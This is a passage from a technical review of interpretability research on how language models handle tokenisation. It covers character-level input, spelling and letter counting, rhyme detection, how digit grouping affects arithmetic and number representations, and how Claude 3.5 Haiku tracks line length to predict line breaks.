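Models without instruction tuning could not respond sensibly to such input. When asked for a recipe, one replied with misspellings such as "Yoou" and "haviin". Zheng and colleagues think these models process the meaning correctly but treat the odd tokens as spelling mistakes and continue in the same style. Training on conversations, where a reply need not resemble the prompt, removes the problem.

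Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, investigated whether the models work with the letters directly or first rebuild their usual tokens. They gave three instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions spelt out in characters, with spaces included as characters. At every layer they compared the activations at each character with the model's starting vectors and noted the five closest tokens. If T is the set of tokens that the tokeniser would normally produce for the question, and P is the set of all tokens noted anywhere in the sequence at that layer, the recovery score is

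R = |T ∩ P| / |T|

Across four sets of questions, the score at the best layer ranged from 51.1% to 96.8%. Counting a token only if it appeared among its own letters lowered the scores slightly without changing the pattern. The results for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens | Change with characters | Recovery at best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
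| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

The amount of recovery does not explain the differences between the models, since Qwen recovered the fewest tokens but lost the least accuracy. When recovery happens may matter more. Gemma recovers most tokens in its early layers, while Llama recovers about three quarters in its middle and late layers. Within a model family, stronger early recovery goes with a smaller loss. On the same questions, Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters lost 24.5, 6.7 and 2.3 points. But Mistral-7B, whose recovery resembles that of Qwen2.5-7B, lost 58.4 points, so something else must contribute.

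To test whether the models need the recovered tokens, Yang and colleagues erased them. For each normal token t, they took the vector w that the model uses to score t as an output, and subtracted (h·w)w from the activations h at the token's letters, in every layer from a chosen one to the last. Accuracy dropped substantially in all three models when the erasure started in the early layers, but hardly changed when it started late. They plot these losses without giving numbers. In Llama, erasing the quarter of tokens recovered early reduced accuracy much more than erasing the larger number present later. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models need the recovered tokens early on to understand the question, and can then do without them.

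The experiment supports this conclusion, but it has some limitations. An erasure that starts earlier covers more layers, so it removes more in total. Yang and colleagues describe no control that erases random directions, whereas Kaplan and colleagues did compare their deletions with random ones. The erasure formula omits the usual division by |w|², so it removes the component along w exactly only if w has length one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the input and output vectors differ, so the erased directions are not the ones the researchers had used to detect the tokens.

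In a second intervention, which does not depend on these directions, Yang and colleagues blocked attention among the letters of each normal token and left all other attention intact. Blocking it in the first five layers reduced recovery in every model, and blocking it from an early layer onwards also reduced accuracy substantially. In one example, they blocked attention only among the letters of "France" in a question about its capital. The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, with "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The model had kept the information that the question was about a capital city but mostly lost the information about which country. This is only one example, but it suggests that the damage was specific, since a general breakdown would have produced nonsense.

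The models rebuild their tokeniser's segmentation from the letters. The method only detects entries in the vocabulary, so it could hardly have found anything else. Even so, the erasure results suggest that later layers depend on those entries, and to that extent the tokeniser still influences the models when the usual tokens are absent from the input. The results do not show what the same networks would have learnt if they had been trained on characters from the start.

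### Spelling and letter counts

These models rebuild words from letters more easily than they recover letters from words. According to *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), language models can spell out single tokens, but a linear classifier could not extract the characters from the tokens' input embeddings. The spelling information must therefore be elsewhere in the network or be encoded nonlinearly.

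Letter counts seem to be easier to find. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with two to nine billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models had to give it as the next token. They did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Yet linear probes at the last token of the word recovered the count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, even for words the probes had not seen in training. Some of this accuracy may come from word length, because long words tend to contain more of any letter.

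According to Datta and colleagues, the models encode the correct count but still answer wrongly, largely because the last two layers lower its probability. In Qwen2.5-3B, for instance, the final layer's attention heads and feedforward network lower that probability by about 9 and 8 percentage points respectively, and the model nearly always answers "1". Probes at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, were also less accurate than those at the word, so some of the information is lost between the two positions.

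The same failure occurs in a task where spelling is irrelevant. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked Llama and Qwen models how many times a word occurs in a list. Linear probes decoded the right count from the models' activations almost perfectly while the models answered wrongly, and removing one late feedforward block changed the wrong answers. Tokenisation explained none of the failure. Because models also miscount whole words, a miscounted letter is weak evidence that the tokeniser is at fault.

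Spelling out the input helps somewhat. In Zheng and colleagues' letter-counting test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 66.5% to 73.5% when it received single characters. Rabe and colleagues trained two versions of their models from scratch, with the same tokeniser and the same text in the same order. In one version, they added information about each token's first 16 bytes to its starting vector, which required almost no extra computation. With 918 million parameters, the ordinary model counted letters correctly 12.6% of the time and the modified one 27.4%. Accuracy at naming the letter at a given position rose from 10.3% to 16.2%, but neither model could reverse a single word.

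This comparison changes almost nothing but the interface, so it shows that the lack of spelling in the input is one cause of the difficulty. It can't be the only one, because the modified model still failed on most words. The modification also helped with ordinary text, presumably because the network had less spelling to work out. Rabe and colleagues estimate that the improvement was equivalent to using about 8% more computation.

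None of these experiments measures the spelling ability of the most capable models. In January 2026 Rabe and colleagues wrote that many models had learnt to answer the well-known question about the letters in "strawberry", but that recent models still failed on small variations of it. A model can in effect retokenise a word by first writing it out letter by letter, but the single-step tests of Datta and colleagues do not allow this.

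### Sounds

Text records pronunciation only through spelling, and English spelling is irregular, so pronunciation is further from the model's input than spelling is. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models and How to Improve Them*, Liao and Shi (2026) trained linear probes to decide whether two words rhyme. They used 200 rhyming pairs and 200 non-rhyming pairs, and left out rhyming pairs with the same last three letters, such as "procrastination" and "verification". The probes reached 79.8% at the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 66.2% at the best layer of the much smaller GPT-2.

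Liao and Shi then put slashes between the letters (b/o/y), which forces the tokeniser to keep them apart. The best score rose to 85.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 79.1% for GPT-2. Normal tokens therefore make rhymes harder to read from the activations. But in Llama-3.1-8B with normal tokens, the probe already scored 72.5% on the starting vectors, before attention had combined any positions. A linear probe should not be able to detect a rhyme at that stage, which suggests the word list contains other clues.

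Liao and Shi's other measure is the distance between a word's token boundaries and its syllable boundaries. They count the places where only one of the two has a break and divide by the number of places where a break is possible. For "musical", the syllables mu | si | cal and the tokens mus | ical disagree at three of six places, a distance of 0.5. They trained separate probes to predict the number of syllables in words with a distance of zero and in words with a distance above 0.25. At 40% of the depth of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes explained 94% of the variation in syllable count for the aligned words and 79% for the misaligned ones.

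This difference is less informative than it appears. An aligned word has as many tokens as syllables by definition, so a probe that only counted tokens would get every aligned word right. When the probes predicted the word's sounds instead, the gap in the same model was much smaller (39% against 35% at the best layer). Liao and Shi say that most of their analysis is correlational. They also found more loanwords and cognates among the misaligned words, and such words may be hard to pronounce for reasons unrelated to tokens.

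Fine-tuning can also reduce the limits on sound. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 4,200 examples, some with phonetic transcriptions, improved its answers about rhymes, syllables and pronunciation without changing the tokeniser's segmentation. It also lowered the model's scores on two general benchmarks by about one point each. Slashes did not reliably improve the models' answers about rhymes, even though they had made rhymes easier to detect with the probes.

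### Models that read bytes

Some models read text as bytes instead of merged tokens. Liao and Shi included two versions of one such model, ByT5, in the rhyme test. The version with 300 million parameters scored 80.1% and the one with 580 million scored 81.0%, about the same as models with seven or eight billion parameters and normal tokens. This fits the idea that finer input helps models with the sound of words, although ByT5 also differs from the others in architecture and training.

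The main obstacle to reading bytes is the extra computation that longer sequences require. Rabe and colleagues note that character-level transformers can match or exceed token-based ones given the same data, but need far more computation. Newer designs try to reduce this computation by learning where to cut the text during training. If such a model learned to cut near word boundaries, it would suggest that words are useful units whatever the input.

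The experiments on merging all used models with ordinary tokenisers, so they do not show whether byte-level models build the same kind of word units. Busigin and Pinter compare a rebuilt word with its single-token form, and Yang and colleagues look for entries in the vocabulary. Both methods would be hard to apply to a byte-level model, which has no single tokens or vocabulary entries for whole words. Kaplan and colleagues use two methods that do not need such entries. In one, a model repeats a word from a single inserted vector. In the other, a classifier is trained to tell real words from shuffled pieces. In Llama-2-7B, that classifier was right 89% of the time from a word's last token but only 61% from the token before it. A similar jump at the last byte of a word would suggest that a byte-level model also assembles whole words.

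## Numbers under different tokenisers

Language models also receive numbers as tokens, and developers have cut numbers in several ways. GPT-3 used ordinary byte-pair encoding, which gave some three-digit numbers a token of their own and split others. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), PaLM, Qwen and early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. Llama 3 forms its groups of three from the left, whereas people who write commas in long numbers group from the right. The number 1234567 can therefore become

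- single digits: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7
- threes from the left: 123 | 456 | 7
- threes from the right: 1 | 234 | 567

The three splits carry the same content but differ in how easily a model can use it.

### Which digits line up

Take the sum 1234567 + 9445322 = 10679889, in which the only carry is at the very front.

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 | 9 4 4 5 3 2 2 | 1 0 6 7 9 8 8 9 |
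| Threes from the left | 123 456 7 | 944 532 2 | 106 798 89 |
| Threes from the right | 1 234 567 | 9 445 322 | 10 679 889 |

When a tokeniser groups digits in threes from the right, each token of the answer to 1234567 + 9445322 is the sum of the two tokens in the same position: 567 + 322 = 889, 234 + 445 = 679 and 1 + 9 = 10. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) states the general rule that grouping c digits at a time from the right turns base-10 arithmetic into arithmetic in base 10ᶜ, with single-digit tokens as the case c = 1.

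When the tokeniser groups digits from the left, this correspondence no longer holds. The first pair gives 123 + 944 = 1067, but the first token of the answer is 106, and the 7 goes into the next token. A token's value also depends on the number's length, as *IGC* (2025) points out for Llama 3.1. The token 123 stands for 1,230,000 in 1234567 but 12,300 in 12345.

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested whether the direction of grouping matters by writing numbers with commas, which forces the tokeniser to group digits from the right. They gave the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eight worked examples, then asked them to add seven- to nine-digit numbers. The commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. The familiarity of commas doesn't seem to explain the gain, since other separators, such as #, worked about as well. Nor does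 the extra computation that added tokens give the model, since extra spaces or separators placed from the left did not help. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also became better at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers when Zheng and colleagues fed it digits grouped from the right without separators.

GPT-3.5's errors also point to the misalignment. When the answer was longer than both inputs, as in the example above, the model's accuracy was only 8.25% with digits grouped from the left. It always got the first three digits right, and nearly every wrong answer had a wrong fourth digit. In the example, that digit is the 7. The first pair of input tokens determines it, but it belongs to the second token of the answer. When the answer was as long as one of the inputs, the model got 844 of 900 problems right. The number of carries made no clear difference.

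Singh and Strouse also found that prompting the models to rewrite the problem first let them regroup the digits and recover most of the lost accuracy. The effect was smaller in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5 but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse assume is smaller than GPT-4. All these models date from 2023. The experiments provide little evidence about how a model represents numbers, because they only altered the input of trained models.

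### Circles and a helix

A model could represent numbers as points on a line or on circles. On a line, it would need great precision to tell 127 from 128. On a circle with period T, the number n lies at (cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T), so numbers with the same remainder after division by T share a point. A circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and one with period 2 separates odd from even numbers. Researchers look for such periodic codes with a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the activations vary at each period as n increases.

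Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260, each a single token, and it reached 99.74% accuracy. The outputs of its late layers had strong Fourier components with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and the feedforward networks also had components with long periods, which indicate the answer's rough size. When the researchers filtered the long periods out of the feedforward networks, accuracy fell to 35.9%, and the model tended to be wrong by 10, 50 or 100 while getting the last digit right. When they filtered the short periods out of the attention layers, accuracy fell to 78.4%, with errors smaller than 6. The model therefore combines an estimate of the answer's size with the answer's remainders when divided by numbers such as 2, 5 and 10.

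Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a formula for the whole code. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, again with single tokens. They model the activations for a number a as h(a) = C·B(a), where

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

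and C is a matrix, fitted by regression, that places these nine values in the model's activation space. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalised helix. For 27 and 77 the values are as follows.

| Component | 27 | 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear term | 27 | 77 |
| Period 2 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Period 5 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, 0.59) |
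| Period 10 | (−0.31, −0.95) | (−0.31, −0.95) |
| Period 100 | (−0.13, 0.99) | (0.13, −0.99) |

The two numbers have the same last digit, so they coincide on three of the circles, but they lie at opposite points on the fourth, which has period 100. By contrast, 28 is close to 27 on the line and the period-100 circle but opposite it on the period-2 circle.

Circles make addition simple because adding numbers means adding their angles. On the period-10 circle, 27 lies at 252° and 5 at 180°. These add up to 432°, a full turn plus 72°, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 32. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. Feedforward networks in layers 14 to 18 then combine them into the helix of the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer.

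To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number and replaced the activations at that number with the helix for the right one. At the layer where this had the most effect, it raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the right number's real activations. Using the nine directions in which the activations vary most raised the score by 6.13, and using a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the result is not just due to the formula's flexibility. Erasing the helix harmed addition about as much as erasing the number's activations entirely. However, the helix did worse than the nine directions on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the activations probably contain structure that the helix misses.

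### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, describe the code differently. They found that when Llama 3 8B adds several numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers have only one wrong digit, often not the last. A model that represented numbers as points on a line would more often be off by one or two.

They then trained probes on the last token of numbers up to 2000 in two models, Llama 3 8B, which has three-digit tokens, and Mistral 7B, which has single-digit tokens. Each probe projects the activations onto a plane and reads one digit from the angle. In base 10, the probes recovered all the digits of a number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Accuracy in other bases was typically no more than 20%, though it was somewhat higher in base 5. A probe that read the whole number from a single circle with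 2000 positions was right less than 1% of the time.

The digit circles and the helix may largely be two ways of reading the same code. They are identical for the last digit, which alone determines a number's position on the helix's period-10 circle. They differ slightly for the tens digit. On the helix's period-100 circle, a number with tens digit t and units digit u lies at 36t + 3.6u degrees, while a circle for the tens digit alone would put it at 36t degrees, so the difference is between 0 and 32.4 degrees. If a probe turns the circle back by 16.2 degrees, the remaining error is at most 16.2 degrees. This is less than half the 36 degrees between neighbouring digits, so rounding always gives the right digit. For example, 27 lies at 97.2 degrees, which becomes 81 degrees after the correction, and the nearest digit is 2, at 72 degrees. Probes like Levy and Geva's would therefore find a tens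 digit in a perfect helix.

Their failure to read the whole number does not contradict the helix either. Two thousand positions on one circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so a little noise is enough to confuse them. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) used probes that combine several periods and recovered exact values with very high accuracy from the starting vectors of the tokens for 0 to 999.

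The two accounts make different predictions about numbers such as 29 and 30. On the helix, these are 3.6 degrees apart on the period-100 circle, whereas on a pure circle for the tens digit they would be 36 degrees apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that numbers left out of the fit take positions continuous with the rest, which favours the helix for numbers below 100. But the main direction of variation in GPT-J's activations has a sharp discontinuity at 100, so three-digit numbers may be encoded somewhat differently.

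Evidence that models use the digit circles is mixed. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved its representation of one digit to the opposite side of that digit's circle. Moving the 7, for example, should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and a number close to it about half the time. A comparable change based on a line worked less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may have other representations of the number, or may have passed some information on before the layer they changed.

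Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found larger effects by changing the calculation instead of the input number. They looked for feedforward neurons that respond to one digit position and copied their activity from one problem to another. For example, copying the activity of the units neurons from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 should change the answer from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. Success rates were similar in OLMo 2 7B and lower in Llama 3 70B. In Llama 3 8B, the three sets of neurons together made up about 60% of the neurons in the layers concerned, so they were not a small specialised group. The main tests excluded additions with carries.

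All three models read and write a three-digit number as one token, but they compute its digits in partly separate pathways. Gemma 2 9B, which has single-digit tokens, has similar pathways. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also found that activations in the deeper layers of a Gemma model form a circle ordered by the answer's hundreds digit. Base-10 structure therefore appears with both kinds of token.

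Models can also carry digits from one token to the next. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes on the last token of a long number recovered the preceding piece with 99% accuracy, though accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens. Early layers join the pieces of a word in a similar way.

### Where the periods come from

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that the frequency of numbers in the training text is sometimes enough to explain why different models have similar periods, without assuming that the models have all discovered the same arithmetic. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, in several other kinds of network and in older word embeddings. The same peaks appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round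 numbers more often.

A peak in the Fourier spectrum also does not guarantee that a linear probe can read the remainder. Suppose a model represents n by a single value, e(n) = 5r + Bm, where r is the last digit of n and m is the number of complete tens. Changing B does not affect the strength of the peak at period 10. With B = 0.03, the numbers 27 and 77 have the values 35.06 and 35.21, while 28 has 40.06, so numbers with the same last digit cluster together. With B = 31, the same three numbers have the values 97, 252 and 102. Numbers with different last digits are mixed along the line, and a linear classifier does little better than guessing.

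Fu and colleagues found the same discrepancy in real networks. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, on the same 10 billion tokens with the Llama 3 tokeniser. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, linear probes for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer's number embeddings and about 0 on the LSTM's, even though the LSTM had the stronger peak. Adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, raised the LSTM's score to 39.

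The training text mattered too. When the researchers replaced every number with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the transformer kept its peaks but its probe score fell to chance. When they kept realistic sequences of numbers but moved them into unrelated text, the score was 28.8. How well a probe can read a number's last digit depends on the words and other numbers around it in the training text. These results weaken studies that rely on spectra alone, but Zhou and colleagues, like Kantamneni and Tegmark, also changed activations and observed the effect on the answers.

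None of these comparisons changes the tokeniser. In eight published models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, linear probes recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. But all eight models represent most or all numbers below 1000 as single tokens.

### Changing the tokeniser before training

Fu and colleagues trained networks from scratch to add numbers of up to six digits, using either tokens of up to three digits or tokens that usually held the whole number. The network with the shorter tokens learnt periods 2, 5 and 10 and had readable remainders, but the other network had neither.

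They attribute this to the task that the tokens create. With three-digit tokens, 567 + 845 = 1412 becomes the token 412 and a carry, so every token of the answer is a sum modulo 1000. Remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 are useful here because these numbers divide 1000. When one token holds the whole answer, the sum never wraps round, so the task does not favour these periods. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found no periodic features in GPT-2-XL when they trained it from scratch on single-token addition. One weakness of the comparison is that covering all six-digit numbers takes about a million tokens, and each appears in training far less often than a three-digit token.

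The numeral system seems to determine the periods. When Fu and colleagues wrote the numbers in base 15, the readable remainders were those modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary periods and the probes stayed at chance. The researchers argue that a network can split the problem into smaller independent ones in bases 10 and 15, which are products of two different primes, but not in base 16, which is a power of 2.

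A tokeniser normally determines the form of both the input and the output. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, separated the two in small four-layer transformers trained on three-digit addition. They wrote all numbers backwards so that a network producing single digits could start with the units, as people do on paper. They used linear probes at the equals sign to test which digits of the answer the network had already computed. The accuracies are averages for the five best versions of each network.

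| Tokens in the problem | Tokens in the answer | Accuracy | Answer digits readable at the equals sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% | Units only |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6% | Units only |
| Single digits | Whole number | 98.9% | All three |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% | All three |

Which digits can be read from the network depends entirely on the form of the answer. A network that must emit the whole number at once has to compute all three digits first, while one that emits single digits can leave the rest for later. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann conclude from the training curves that accuracy also depends on the form of the answer. Their figures support this less clearly, since splitting the numbers in the problem into single digits raised accuracy from 85.3% to 98.9% when the answer was one token. Reversing the numbers also makes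 it unusually easy to postpone digits. In normal order, the first digit can depend on carries from digits the network has not yet written, and the researchers acknowledge that networks partly work out later digits when the task requires it.

The experiments suggest that the tokeniser affects where and when a model represents parts of a number more than it affects the base-10 structure. Llama 3 can store 27's position on each circle in the starting vector of a single token. A model with single-digit tokens has no single vector for 27 to start from, so it has to assemble the number in its layers. The two kinds of model will also tend to have computed different digits of an answer at the same point in a calculation. Circles with base-10 periods have appeared in both kinds after training on ordinary text, where people write numbers in base 10, but in networks trained only on addition, the tokeniser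 can determine whether the circles appear.

Larger models may also overcome some of the difficulty that longer tokens cause. *Number Cookbook* (2024) trained models with 0.1, 0.9 and 3 billion parameters on number tasks, using tokens of up to one, two or three digits. Longer tokens made learning much harder for the two smaller sizes and less so for the largest, and they had no clear advantage at any size. These tests measured accuracy and did not examine the models' activations.

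The strongest test would still be to train the same network on ordinary text with different digit groupings. Singh and Strouse called this the "gold experiment" but noted that three-digit tokens compress numbers, so the same number of training tokens would cover different amounts of text. *TokSuite* (2025) has since released 14 language models with the same architecture, training data and initial weights but different tokenisers. Probing number representations in the models that group digits differently would show whether the circles learnt from ordinary text depend on the tokeniser.

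## Line length in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Many of the emails, court rulings and source files in language models' training data have lines of limited width. To predict such text, a model must output a newline, the token that ends a line, whenever the next word would not fit. A person can see how much room is left, but a model has to work it out from token index numbers, which do not show how long each token is.

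In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in 2024, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at the last word boundary within a fixed width, using widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. The text does not include the width, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. By the third line, it predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

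Suppose the width is 50 and the current line reads "The ferry to the island leaves every morning". This line has 44 characters, so six remain. If the next word is "between", it needs eight characters, one for the space and seven for the letters. The calculation is

50 − 44 − (1 + 7) = −2

The result is negative, so the model should break the line. A five-letter word such as "after" would just fit.

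To find out how the model does this calculation, the researchers used a dictionary of 10 million features, learnt by a model related to the sparse autoencoder. They traced which features excited or inhibited which others on a single prompt, and found features for the number of characters used so far, the line width and the space left. They had first tried using only probes and activation patching, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For example, they had not expected the model to represent the line width only at newline tokens.

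### Adding up token lengths

The model has learnt how long its tokens are. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the starting vectors of tokens of each length from 1 to 14 characters, and the averages formed a roughly circular pattern. Three directions captured 70% of the variation among them.

Attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into a count of the characters since the last newline. A head's attention weights add up to one, so it averages the tokens and cannot simply sum their lengths. It estimates how many tokens the line contains by using the last newline as a default target. For the first few tokens of a line, the head attends only to the newline, and after that it spreads its attention over recent tokens. The weight remaining on the newline therefore roughly indicates how many tokens have passed. The head's output corresponds to that number multiplied by the average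 token length, with a correction if the recent tokens are unusually long or short.

One head in the first layer, for instance, attends to the newline for about four tokens, during which its output indicates a count between 5 and 20. After that, its output indicates about 40, which is right for eight tokens of five characters. Short tokens lower this estimate and long ones raise it. If each word of the ferry line is one token, the line has eight tokens averaging 5.5 characters, so the head's estimate should be somewhat above 40.

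Other heads stop attending to the newline earlier or later, and the heads together are more accurate than any one alone. The combined output of five heads in the first layer accounts for 93% of the variation in the true count, and the combined output of 11 heads in the first two layers accounts for 97%. The feedforward networks contribute about a quarter as much as attention.

### A curve in six dimensions

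Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the model's activations after these layers for each count from 1 to 150. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among the 150 averages. In this six-dimensional space, the averages lie along a twisting curve. In the first three dimensions, the curve resembles a helix, much like the one for numbers in arithmetic.

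Ten features from the dictionary each cover part of the curve. One responds to counts of about 35 to 55, another to about 45 to 65, and usually two are active at once. The ranges widen as the count increases. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons in the brains of mammals that are active when the animal is in a particular place. The ten features alone reconstructed the curve closely, with slight kinks. Dictionaries of three different sizes contained features with very similar ranges, so the division is not specific to one dictionary. Some features also depend on the line width.

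A linear probe on the activations after the second layer accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the count. The probe succeeds by using only the part of the curve that rises steadily with the count, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model represents the count along a straight line. A finer test, with a separate probe for each count, was typically off by about five characters. That error is too large for the ferry line, which "between" would overrun by only two characters, but the next few layers make the representation more precise.

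To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers removed the space that contains it from the activations of one early layer. This greatly worsened the model's predictions where the next token was a newline and had little effect elsewhere. Removing a random space of the same size served as the control. They also changed the count itself. In one prompt with a width of 50, the last line has 42 characters and ends just before the word "aluminum", which does not fit. The researchers replaced the activations h with

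h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average activation vector for count c. They did this at the last two tokens in three early layers, lowering the count at the earlier token by six to keep the two consistent. By varying c, they could change whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions of the curve.

### Why the code is curved

If a model has to represent 150 counts with vectors no longer than 1, it can place neighbouring counts further apart on a curve than on a straight line.

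- On a straight line from −1 to 1, neighbouring counts are 2/149 ≈ 0.013 apart.
- On a circle of radius 1, they are 2 sin(π/150) ≈ 0.042 apart.
- A curve can also combine two circles of radius 1/√2, going round the first once and the second five times. Its vectors still have length 1, but neighbours are now about 0.15 apart, more than eleven times as far as on the line.

The model could also separate the counts on a line by using longer vectors, but this works badly in a transformer. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size, so vectors that differ only in length become identical.

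The extra turns have a cost. In the two-circle example, the similarity (the dot product) of two counts that are d apart is

½ cos(2πd/150) + ½ cos(10πd/150)

The similarity is 1 for identical counts, falls to −0.10 for counts that are 15 apart, and rises again to 0.65 for counts that are 30 apart. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of rise and fall in Claude 3.5 Haiku and call it ringing. They argue that it is the best a model can do with few dimensions. Ideally, each count would be similar to its neighbours and unrelated to all the others, which is easy to achieve with 150 dimensions. The best approximation of that pattern in five dimensions shows ringing. A simulation in which 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their nearest neighbours and repelled the rest also showed ringing. Both the approximation and the simulation are simplified, since they join the highest count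 to the lowest in a closed loop, whereas a line of text has a beginning and an end.

A curve also makes it easier to compare two counts. An attention head converts the activations at the current position into a query vector and those at each earlier position into a key vector. It attends most where the dot product of the two is largest. If the model represented the characters used and the line width as single numbers, the dot product would multiply them, and no threshold on the product could detect that a line is nearly full. The ferry line would score 44 × 50 = 2,200, but 44 characters on a line of width 100 would score 4,400, although that line has far more room left.

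If character counts and line widths lie on a circle, a head can detect that six characters remain by rotating the count. If each character corresponds to 2.4 degrees, 150 characters make a full turn, a count of 44 lies at 105.6 degrees, and a width of 50 lies at 120 degrees. Rotating the count forward by six characters, or 14.4 degrees, aligns it with the width and produces the maximum score of 1. With a width of 100, which lies at 240 degrees, the score would be cos 120° = −0.5. The same rotation detects six remaining characters for any width.

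### Estimating the space left

Claude 3.5 Haiku contains attention heads that work this way, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. At each newline, the model uses a second curve to represent the length of the line that has just ended, again with features that respond to different ranges. In the activations, the directions for the count and the width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head transforms them, the similarity is close to 1 where the width is slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends to the last newline when the line is almost full. A random head from the same layer showed almost no such structure.

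The model uses about three boundary heads at a time, each with a different offset. One head would not be enough, because its output can be nearly the same on both sides of its peak. For example, the first head in one set of three responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters. The other two change most over different ranges, so the sum of all three distinguishes values across the whole range. This sum forms a curve in a plane that captures 92% of the variation in the activations for different amounts of space left. As before, removing the plane mainly affected the prediction of newlines. Changing the position on the plane changed whether the model broke the line in the aluminium prompt.

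The space left on a line is measured from the current token, so it shrinks with every word, while the line width stays the same. The study does not explain how the model infers that width from several earlier lines whose lengths may differ by a few characters. The model might use the longest line or give more weight to recent ones.

### The length of the next word

The model finally compares the space left with the length of the word it predicts next. Gurnee and colleagues found that, about 90% of the way through the model, the activations represent these two quantities along nearly perpendicular directions. A weighted sum of the activations can then subtract one from the other, which would be impossible if both quantities changed the activations in the same way. A flat boundary is therefore enough to separate words that fit from words that don't. In the ferry example, six characters remain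 and the next word needs eight, so this case falls on the side of the boundary where the line should break.

The researchers derived such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. It correctly ranks a position where a newline belongs above one where it does not 91% of the time. Some of the errors occur because the model predicts the wrong next word. The model also has features that respond only when the predicted word is too long to fit, and these raise the probability of a newline. Other features respond when the word just fits and lower that probability.

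Ideally, when words are too long to fit on the line, a model would transfer all of their probability to the newline, not just that of the most likely word. Gurnee and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without line breaks, and concluded that it does not seem to do this. They did not work out how the model handles words made of several tokens.

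### Character pairs that disrupt the count

Some of the heads that measure line width normally attend from one newline to the previous one. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that in certain files these heads attend to the characters @@ instead. Git, a program that tracks changes to source code, uses @@ as a marker in its lists of changes, where it can make sense to start the count at the marker rather than the newline.

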